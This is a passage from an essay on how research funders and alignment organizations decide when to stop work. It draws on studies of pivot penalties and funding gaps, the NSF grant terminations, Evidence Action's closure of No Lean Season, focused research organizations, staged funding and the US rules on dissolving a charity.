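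OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024. A student whose fellowship started that spring would still have had most of the year left, and their university place did not depend on OpenAI. But the grant announcement lists no recipients, and public accounts of what they achieved are hard to find. The program was meant partly to bring in people who had never worked on alignment, and without a list, outsiders can't tell how many of them stayed after the money ran out. The people best placed to find out had left OpenAI or moved to other teams.

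### Renewal as a habit

Both programs had an end built in, but many grants do not end after one term. Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought, for example, grew every year. The AI Security Institute could turn down more than 700 applicants without closing anything. Refusing a group that a funder has supported for six years is much harder than refusing a stranger, because the program officer knows the staff and they will lose their jobs.

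Publication counts can also mislead a strict funder. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares researchers who kept their topics and methods through the rise of deep learning with those who changed. Those who kept them published more papers both before and after the shift, but their work became less influential. This loss of influence was close to zero in 2013–15 and grew until it was clear by 2022, so a funder who reviewed such a group after three years would have seen plenty of publications and no sign of a problem. In the same data, teams with older collaborations had lower productivity and impact, which would fit the idea that long-established teams adapt less well. These are correlations, and the researchers who changed may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that a funder who renews productive groups can easily support a direction for too long.

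Donors find it harder to stop renewing grants when a group depends on them. A donor who supplies nine-tenths of a group's budget knows that refusing to renew amounts to closing the group. The donor then faces much the same decision as a board considering whether to dissolve its own organization, but with less information about the work.

### Money moves faster than people

A funder can move next year's budget to a different subject in an afternoon, but researchers take longer to switch because they have to learn the new subject's methods and earn the trust of the people already working in it.

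*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much more money it takes to attract scientists whose own work is further from a funder's chosen topic. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which sometimes requests proposals on a specific topic and sets money aside for them. His model accounts for scientists who may not apply because they expect strong rivals.

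Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, would take a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to an earlier version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Those two figures imply an increase from about $330,000 to about $1.3 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure, only the phrase "a substantial amount of funding".

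A request's similarity to a scientist's past work affects whether they pursue it far more than money does. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the article, a request in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on that decision as one at the 80th percentile. These numbers suggest that most of the Superalignment grants were probably too small to draw an established scientist far from their current research, though switching may be easier for machine learning researchers, who may need little more than computing time, than for medical researchers, who have laboratories to re-equip. Students look like better value because they have less to give up.

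Myers finds that the scientists who pursue these targeted grants are more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost of directing research. But his estimates imply a tradeoff for funders who choose existing groups because they are easy to stop funding. Researchers who barely changed their subject to get the grant can drop the new work without much trouble, but they may have done something similar anyway. The funder gets a real test of a new idea when researchers move a long way from their old subject, but those researchers then have to move again.

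A second move could damage their work. In a 2025 *Nature* article on what they call the "pivot penalty", Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how much the journals cited in a paper differed from those its authors had cited before. Across millions of papers, impact fell steeply as the difference grew. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were in the most cited 5% for their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. Patents showed the same pattern.

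In the Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praises the study's data and breadth but is less sure of its interpretation. The reviewer objects that the study includes too little about the benefits of changing subject, and suggests that some of the penalty might come from the timing of rewards or from changes in journals' preferences.

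Part of the penalty may come from how other people judge newcomers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a penalty even among applicants to doctoral programs, who have little expertise or reputation to lose. Those who changed discipline and got in were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce outstanding work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage at admission. If this also holds later in a career, a funder leaving a subject could cheaply help its former recipients by introducing them to people in the subject they move to.

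*Become a better you* (2021) follows more than 14,000 physicists and finds, by contrast, that those who changed direction more were more likely to gain citations per paper, and gained more of them, while their output stayed about the same. The results may conflict less than they seem to. The physicists chose when to move, and people tend to move when they have spotted a good opportunity, whereas a researcher whose grant has lapsed moves because the money has gone. Hill and colleagues studied researchers whom events had pushed out of an area or pulled into a new one, including scientists who turned to COVID-19, and still found a penalty.

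The penalty for pivoting is also measured against staying in a field that still works. Alignment researchers whose idea has failed would be staying with an idea that doesn't. Researchers who stuck to their old methods through the deep learning boom kept publishing but lost influence. A pivot may halve a team's expected impact and still be its best option, whether the team is in an independent organization or a university lab.

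### What an interruption does to a lab

NIH renewals often arrive late, which gives researchers good evidence on what happens when money stops. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, looked at spending in the two years around such delays. Affected labs spent over 20% less in an average month and over 90% less at the lowest point. Most of the cut was in payments to employees, and scientists with other grants cut those payments less.

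*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) tracked lab employees by linking university payrolls to tax and earnings records. In labs that relied on a single R01, NIH's standard research grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member later had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points. This was a 40% increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. About half of the people affected appear to have left the country for good.

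These labs lost three people in a hundred because money they could reasonably expect came a few weeks late. That loss may seem modest, but a refusal would presumably do more damage, unless the staff knew a year ahead that it was coming. Funders also miss much of the harm because they hear from the professor and seldom from the postdoc who has left.

The US government did something much harsher in 2025, when it began ending grants in the middle of their terms. By May, NSF had terminated more than 1,700, according to the American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. She received no official explanation and had thought this was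 the safest of her three NSF grants. She still had her job and the other two grants.

Nearly 200 of the terminated grants belonged to Harvard, where the government ended NSF awards as a group. Harvard held one of the first AI safety awards, but neither NSF's announcement nor AERA's report shows whether that project lost its funding. Harvard made up some of the loss itself. Harvard Magazine's *What Research Is at Risk in Harvard’s Federal Funding Cuts?* (2025) reports that the university set aside $250 million for research, beyond the $500 million it normally spends each year. Its largest faculty, Arts and Sciences, planned to cover 80% of the operating costs of terminated grants for tenure-track professors, and to pay the tuition and stipends of graduate students those grants had supported.

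A termination differs from a lapse because the researchers had been promised the money and had planned around it. In both cases, the cost falls on the group that held the grant or on its host institution. Harvard could pay because it is very rich. A small college could not have done so, and a nonprofit with one grant has no university to cover the loss.

The terminations also show that when a funder can easily withdraw money from failed work, it can do the same to good work. NSF had changed its announced priorities, and many of the grants it ended were about diversity or misinformation. In April 2026 it suspended 18 more grants at the University of California, Berkeley, on a wide range of topics, claiming that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks these cases, reports that the researchers say they had received none.

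### Failures that nobody announces

When a grant ends on schedule, no one has an obvious occasion to explain what went wrong. The final report goes to the funder, the professor lists the papers on a CV, and both can describe the project as complete. An organization's closure is more likely to produce an explanation, because supporters ask why it closed and some founders answer them.

The researchers can also continue the same work by presenting it as research in another field. This is easiest when a project already belongs to two fields, as many of NSF's did. Virginia Tech and Berkeley were to study safety in power systems, and the University of Virginia was to stress test the software of self-driving cars. An energy funder or a carmaker might pay for the next stage, and it would not be dishonest to ask. But if the methods had proved useless for general AI safety, a successful application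 to a carmaker would give nobody a reason to report that.

NSF tried to prevent relabeling at the application stage. It refused proposals that applied existing methods without addressing safety, and those that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks. Applicants had to state precisely what safety meant for their system and how they would test it. These rules kept ordinary machine learning research from being funded as safety research, but they could not stop safety research from turning into something else after the award.

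Funders have their own reasons not to say publicly that an idea failed. The program officer who picked the project would have to admit a mistake, and the statement could hurt young researchers who did good work on the idea. Funders find it easier to say only that priorities have changed.

### Who pays when the money stops

The original complaint about independent organizations still holds. Closing one requires a board vote, usually on the advice of a director who will lose a job and a life's project. The professor in the example above never faced such a decision. The funder said no, and the work stopped because continuing would have taken effort. FHI's short contracts had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

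Researchers with secure jobs, such as tenured professors or established teams in a company, also lose little by reporting that an idea didn't work. DeepMind's account of its autoencoder research is a good example. Few founders are in that position while they are still raising money. So when researchers say nothing after a grant lapses, as often happens, it is because they have no need to report. A funder can change that by asking for a frank account and publishing it.

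The savings depend on the recipient having other income and go mostly to the funder and the senior researchers. The table compares an independent organization with one main donor to a university group with other grants.

| Cost | The organization closes | The group's grant lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to stop | The board must vote to end it | The funder declines to renew |
| Lost jobs | Everyone, including the leaders | Mostly postdocs and other staff on the grant |
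| Pay during the gap | Reserves or an exit grant | The university or other grants |
| Changing subject | Each person finds new work, often separately | The group changes together, or returns to its old subject |
| Explaining the failure | Supporters are likely to ask | Often nobody does |

When a grant lapses, no one has to vote on closing the group or do the legal work of dissolving a charity, and its leaders don't have to defend their own jobs. But junior staff and the host institution have to deal with the gap in funding, and later researchers may repeat the experiment if no one explains why the work stopped. A nonprofit that depends on one grant avoids very little this way, because the funder makes the decision instead of the board and the staff still lose their jobs.

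## How can an organization be set up so that it stops at the right time?

Founders and funders can decide a lot before the work begins, when nobody has a job to defend yet. They first need a rule for when to stop, which is usually to continue only while the next period of work is worth more than the best other use of the same people and money. Under this rule, a project may need to end even though it is making progress, as FHI's work on human enhancement did once its researchers thought AI mattered more.

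Money already spent plays no part in this comparison, because it is gone whether or not the work continues. What it bought does matter, because a team that has spent $5 million on software may get more done next year than a team without it, which is a reason to continue. A founder prone to escalation of commitment may find it hard to separate the software's usefulness from the amount spent on it.

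The decision to stop should also depend on how easily the work could resume. A theorist can easily return to a problem after two years, so stopping too early is a small mistake. A team of fifteen engineers will have scattered by then, so its leaders should want stronger evidence before breaking it up. Sometimes waiting also makes the work cheaper, as it did for Ought's experiments.

Work can also be worth continuing for what the team will learn from it. Suppose six more months cost $1 million and have a one-in-five chance of a result that would make the following years worth $8 million more than any alternative. The expected gain is $1.6 million, more than the $1 million cost, so the team should continue, even though it will most likely learn only that it should stop. The trouble with the rule is that it depends on estimates like these, and the founder, who is usually best placed to make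 them, also has the most to lose from a low estimate.

### What a slow ending costs

The same kind of arithmetic gives a rough price for staying open too long. All the figures in this example are invented.

In a hypothetical case, a research direction costs $2 million a year and has a 60% chance of failing. If it fails in a new organization, the organization stays open for another 18 months, which costs $3 million, and then spends $200,000 on winding down. If it fails in an existing group, the group's grant has six months left, which costs $1 million. If all this later spending is wasted, a failure wastes $2.2 million more in the new organization than in the existing group. With a 60% chance of failure, the new organization is therefore $1.32 million more expensive on average.

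Much depends on how long the organization stays open.

| Months open after the failure | Wasted by the new organization | Expected extra cost compared with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.7 million | −$0.18 million |
| 6 | $1.2 million | $0.12 million |
| 12 | $2.2 million | $0.72 million |
| 18 | $3.2 million | $1.32 million |
| 24 | $4.2 million | $1.92 million |

The two options cost the same if the organization closes just under five months after the failure. A small group with no reserves may have to close that quickly, while MIRI went about two years without a main plan.

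The difference also disappears if the new organization does something useful after its first idea fails. If its later work is worth about 73% of what the same money would buy elsewhere, it wastes only $800,000 over the 18 months, or $1 million including the cost of winding down. This comparison favors the new organization because it still counts the existing group's last six months as a complete waste. If both groups' later work is worth 73%, the new organization costs about $440,000 more.

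$1.32 million can be small compared with the value of success. If success were worth $50 million, a new organization would make up the $1.32 million by raising the chance of success from 40% to about 42.5%.

### How Evidence Action ended No Lean Season

A stop condition is a result or date, agreed in advance, at which work ends unless someone makes a fresh case for it. One example comes from Evidence Action, a charity that tests ways of helping poor people and expands the ones that work. In WJCT's public radio report *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money*, Karen Levy of Evidence Action said the charity keeps testing its programs as they grow and has vowed to shut down any that have no impact.

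One of those programs, No Lean Season, worked in northern Bangladesh, where farm laborers have little work and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest. It lent poor households about $20 so that one person could travel to a job elsewhere. In the first experiment, in 2008, the offer of money raised the share of households sending a worker away from 36% to 58%. People in those households ate 550 to 700 more calories a day, according to VoxDev's *The path to scale*. A second trial in 2014 also went well, and by 2017 the program was reaching more than 150,000 households a year.

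Then a large trial of the 2017 program found no effect on migration and no statistically significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, removed the program from its list of top charities, with Evidence Action's agreement. In November 2018 Evidence Action stopped raising money for it.

Mushfiq Mobarak, a Yale economist who had helped run the original experiment, suspected that the loan officers had stopped offering loans once they met their targets. If so, the first people in line would have been those who were going to travel anyway. Evidence Action paid for another round of loans and another trial to test this. WJCT (2019) reported that Evidence Action would not seek new funding unless it could confirm the problem and fix it.

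Evidence Action never got to apply that condition. In February 2019 it heard allegations that the local organization running the program had sought to bribe officials for a permit, and it ended the partnership. Investigators could not corroborate any bribe, but the partner did not cooperate fully with them. Rebuilding the program with another partner might have taken one to two years. The loss of the partner "tipped the balance", according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, and Evidence Action decided to close the program before the new trial had produced results.

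Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives a reason very close to the stopping rule. The charity said that rebuilding the program would cost too much compared with other things it could do, not that the loans didn't work. It let the researchers finish the trial so that others could use the results. The leftover money that had come through GiveWell went to a program that treats children for parasitic worms. GiveWell planned to recommend that a major donor cut its next grant to that program by the same amount, so that the closure would not give it a windfall.

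The later results were better than those of 2017, but still disappointing. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2018 loans raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two districts where the pilots had taken place and had no effect in the new districts. The lender had judged its loan officers by how many loans they made. The paper estimates that the officers put nearly twice as much effort into reaching people who would have migrated anyway as into reaching those who would migrate only with a loan. The idea might therefore have worked with better delivery, at least in some places.

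Evidence Action's promise to close programs with "no impact" did not cover a program with an effect of 12 points in two districts and none in the others. For that, it would have needed to name the smallest effect that justified the cost. The promise still helped, because the charity had already stopped fundraising when it lost its partner, so fewer donors expected the program to continue. Closing was also easier for Evidence Action than it would be for most alignment groups, since it had other programs to run and its leaders kept their jobs.

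Ought, for example, could have told its donors in 2018 that it would stop testing factored cognition unless, by a set date, judges did better with deep trees of claims than with shallow ones. It would probably have missed the date, because the team was still struggling to find a suitable task, and it might have had good grounds to ask for another year. But the donors would have learned how the research was going when Ought had to ask.

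### Organizations with an end date

An end date is simpler than a stop condition based on results, which needs someone to judge the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Survives the Trip From Blue-Sky to the Real World* argues that a bureaucracy left alone will nearly always choose stability over renewal, whether or not its work is going well, because nothing inside the system forces it to change. An end date at least forces the organization to consider closing.

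The clearest recent attempt is the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit that builds one tool or dataset for a whole scientific field and is supposed to finish. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the model in 2020. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Rodriques recalls that they originally advised giving each FRO five years of funding upfront and then having it "spin down or spin out". He now thinks the term should fit the work, so three or seven years would also be fine.

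Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch focused research organizations (FROs). *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* describes teams of 10 to 30 people with $20–50 million to spend over three to seven years. The first five-year terms are only now running out, so it is too early to know how well the end dates hold. By late 2025 a few FROs had become new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first big commercial spin-outs soon. He and Gamick mention none that closed because its idea had failed, and Convergent Research lists ten FROs without marking any as closed.

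An end date doesn't have to lead to closure. The Lean FRO, which develops the programming language and proof checker Lean, began in August 2023 with a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. It plans to become a foundation like the one that supports Linux, which makes sense because mathematicians will still need the software after 2028. But this makes the five years a deadline for finding permanent support. An organization whose idea has failed could use its end date the same way if its donors were loyal enough.

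Convergent's experience with milestones is more useful so far. It first copied the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, which writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could predict the right goals years ahead. They now tell FROs to keep a fixed overall aim, revise their short-term goals several times a year and set a few go/no-go points to test whether the project still makes sense. A bad result at one may justify stopping early. Convergent also sits on FROs' boards and deals with their funders, so someone other than the founder can ask whether to stop.

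The Lean FRO also reviews its plans often. In September 2026 it switched from yearly plans to six-month ones because its field was changing quickly. In its roadmap for that period, it turned down a frequent request for debugging tools, reasoning that AI agents are getting good at finding bugs and the tools matter less every month. The tools would have been useful, but the developers had more valuable work to do.

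Older institutions have tied the end of a program to a date that has little to do with its results. The Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, chooses research areas that it expects to last about fifteen years. It adopted this plan in the late 2010s, so no area chosen under it has reached the end of its term. Germany's Max Planck Society builds each department around a director and usually closes the department when the director retires. The society can then appoint someone in a different field or change the focus of a whole institute. In 2007 it turned its history institute in Göttingen into one that studies religious and ethnic diversity.

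Closing a department when its director retires is a good way to prevent renewal out of habit, because the director can't easily argue with the date. But retirement is a poor test of an idea, since a department may spend twenty years on a bad one or close halfway through a good one. An alignment nonprofit with one program has no parent organization to take back its building or keep its administrators, so its staff have more reason than a department's staff to fight an end date.

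### Paying in stages

A funder can get some of the benefit of an end date by paying in stages, with each payment depending on the results of the previous stage. In the invented example, a new organization that had no other money and received six months of funding at a time would waste $1.2 million after a failure instead of $3.2 million. The expected extra cost would fall from $1.32 million to $120,000.

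Staged funding only works if the funder is willing to withhold the next payment. Each stage must also be long enough to produce a result, or the group will spend it writing the next application. Good researchers may also turn down a job that could end in six months. Convergent wants to use staging mainly at the beginning, with just enough money for a team to attempt its first hard problems and find out whether a full FRO is practical. That seems the best time for it, because the team is still small and few people have moved to a new city to join.

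NSF is now trying staged funding on a large scale. Its X-Labs program will give independent research teams up to $1.5 billion, structured around milestones, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*. Earlier, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* proposed giving such labs long-term missions and renewing only the most successful. The program is too new to show whether NSF will cut off a lab that misses its milestones.

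*The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) summarizes a warning from an essay in *Science* that institutes with block funding may develop their own hierarchies and rigid habits, while grants, though bureaucratic, leave scientists free to move. Skeptics make a similar case against new alignment organizations. The objection applies more strongly to long block grants than to staged ones, but a staged grant that the funder always renews works like a block grant.

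### Borrowing a legal body

Fiscal sponsorship makes closing easier. A sponsored project has no board or tax status of its own, so it can end without anyone dissolving a charity. The sponsor finishes the contracts, files the accounts and passes any remaining money to similar work.

An alignment project that starts as a sponsored project of another organization could put off much of its legal and administrative setup until it knows whether its idea works. SPARC, a coalition that promotes open access to research, was a sponsored project of the New Venture Fund until it became independent in June 2025. According to Knowledgespeak's *SPARC to transition to independent nonprofit status effective June 1*, it then had to incorporate, apply for tax-exempt status (which it expected to take six to eight months), hire a payroll and benefits company, and arrange its own accountants and lawyers.

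The savings are mostly administrative. In the invented example, they would reduce the $200,000 cost of winding down but not the $3 million cost of staying open, because the researchers want to keep their jobs whoever formally employs them. A sponsor could shorten those 18 months if its agreement with the project set a stop condition and let the sponsor enforce it.

A sponsor can also get into trouble of its own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported the end of Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that had worked for the New Venture Fund and two similar funds. Republicans had often attacked Arabella for its links to Democratic donors. The three funds had helped move nearly $1.2 billion to almost 200 projects in a year. Probably few of the projects had much to do with the dispute, but they all depended on organizations caught up in it, much as FHI depended on a faculty's administrators.

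### Where a charity's money can go

In the United States, an independent charity that dissolves must by law first pay its debts. It must then use what is left for charitable purposes, usually by giving it to another charity, or hand it to a government for public use. The directors can pay staff reasonable severance but cannot divide the remaining money among themselves.

Donors usually can't demand their money back unless the grant agreement allows it. If a donor gave money for a specific purpose, the charity generally needs the donor's consent or a court's permission to use it for another. State attorneys general enforce these rules, and many states require a charity to notify the attorney general before it dissolves or sells most of its assets. In California, for example, a charity must normally give at least 20 days' notice of such a sale.

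A founder can use these rules to make closing easier. The board could decide in the first year which charity would receive any leftover money and who would look after the data and software. A team that no longer believes in its idea might then feel less obliged to spend its reserves, because it would know the money was going to a charity that could use it.

A sale to an insider needs more care, because a founder could use donations to build a product, sell it cheaply to their own company and keep the profit. Federal tax law penalizes insiders who get more from a charity than they give in return. The rule covers anyone who has had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, so a founder can't avoid it by resigning just before the sale.

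If a charity sold software worth $5 million to its founder for $3 million, the founder would receive an excess benefit of $2 million. The founder would owe a tax of 25% of that, or $500,000, and would have to repay the $2 million with interest. If the founder failed to repay it in time, they would owe a further tax of 200%, or $4 million. Directors who knowingly approved the sale could also owe a tax.

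The charity can protect itself by having directors with no stake in the deal approve it in advance, rely on an independent valuation or comparable sales, and record their reasons at the time. The tax authority then presumes that the price was fair unless it can show otherwise. Ought's sale of Elicit followed the main parts of this procedure. The procedure makes a spin-out slower and more expensive, particularly when the buyer pays in shares of a new company, which are hard to value. But a founder who expects to turn research into a product can prepare by recruiting early a few directors who will have no stake in the company.

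### The objection from slow research

Many researchers would object that end dates and early tests favor work with quick results. Basic research often looks useless for years, and a group that has to pass a test every six months will choose problems it can solve in that time. Marblestone and Gamick found that science "doesn't run on a clock", even though they want their teams to move fast.

This danger depends on how often a test rejects sound ideas. In another invented example, a direction takes three years, costs $6 million, and has a 40% chance of success. After six months and $1 million, the funder runs a test that rejects half of bad ideas but also a tenth of good ones. On average the test saves $1.7 million, but it lowers the chance of success from 40% to 36%. If the saved money has no special use, the test does more harm than good whenever success is worth more than $42.5 million.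 Many alignment donors would value success at far more than that.

The conclusion changes if other equally promising directions are waiting for money. The $1.7 million saved would pay for more than a quarter of another three-year attempt, adding about 11 percentage points' worth of success, compared with the four points given up. An early test like this one therefore makes sense only when there are more good ideas than money, and alignment donors disagree about whether that is true. Those who think good ideas are scarce should still test, but stop work only after a result that a sound idea would almost never produce.

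The tests for when to stop can also be better suited to the research. Theorists could agree to stop if they can't state their main conjecture precisely after two years, which is fairer than requiring a proof. ARC's conjecture about beating random sampling would have passed such a test, but its hope of noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons might have failed.

Slow research may need a longer term, and fifteen years, as at Janelia, would suit many theorists. But for anyone who expects artificial general intelligence in about nine years, as MIRI's median researcher did in 2023, a direction that needs fifteen years has already failed, even with a longer grant.
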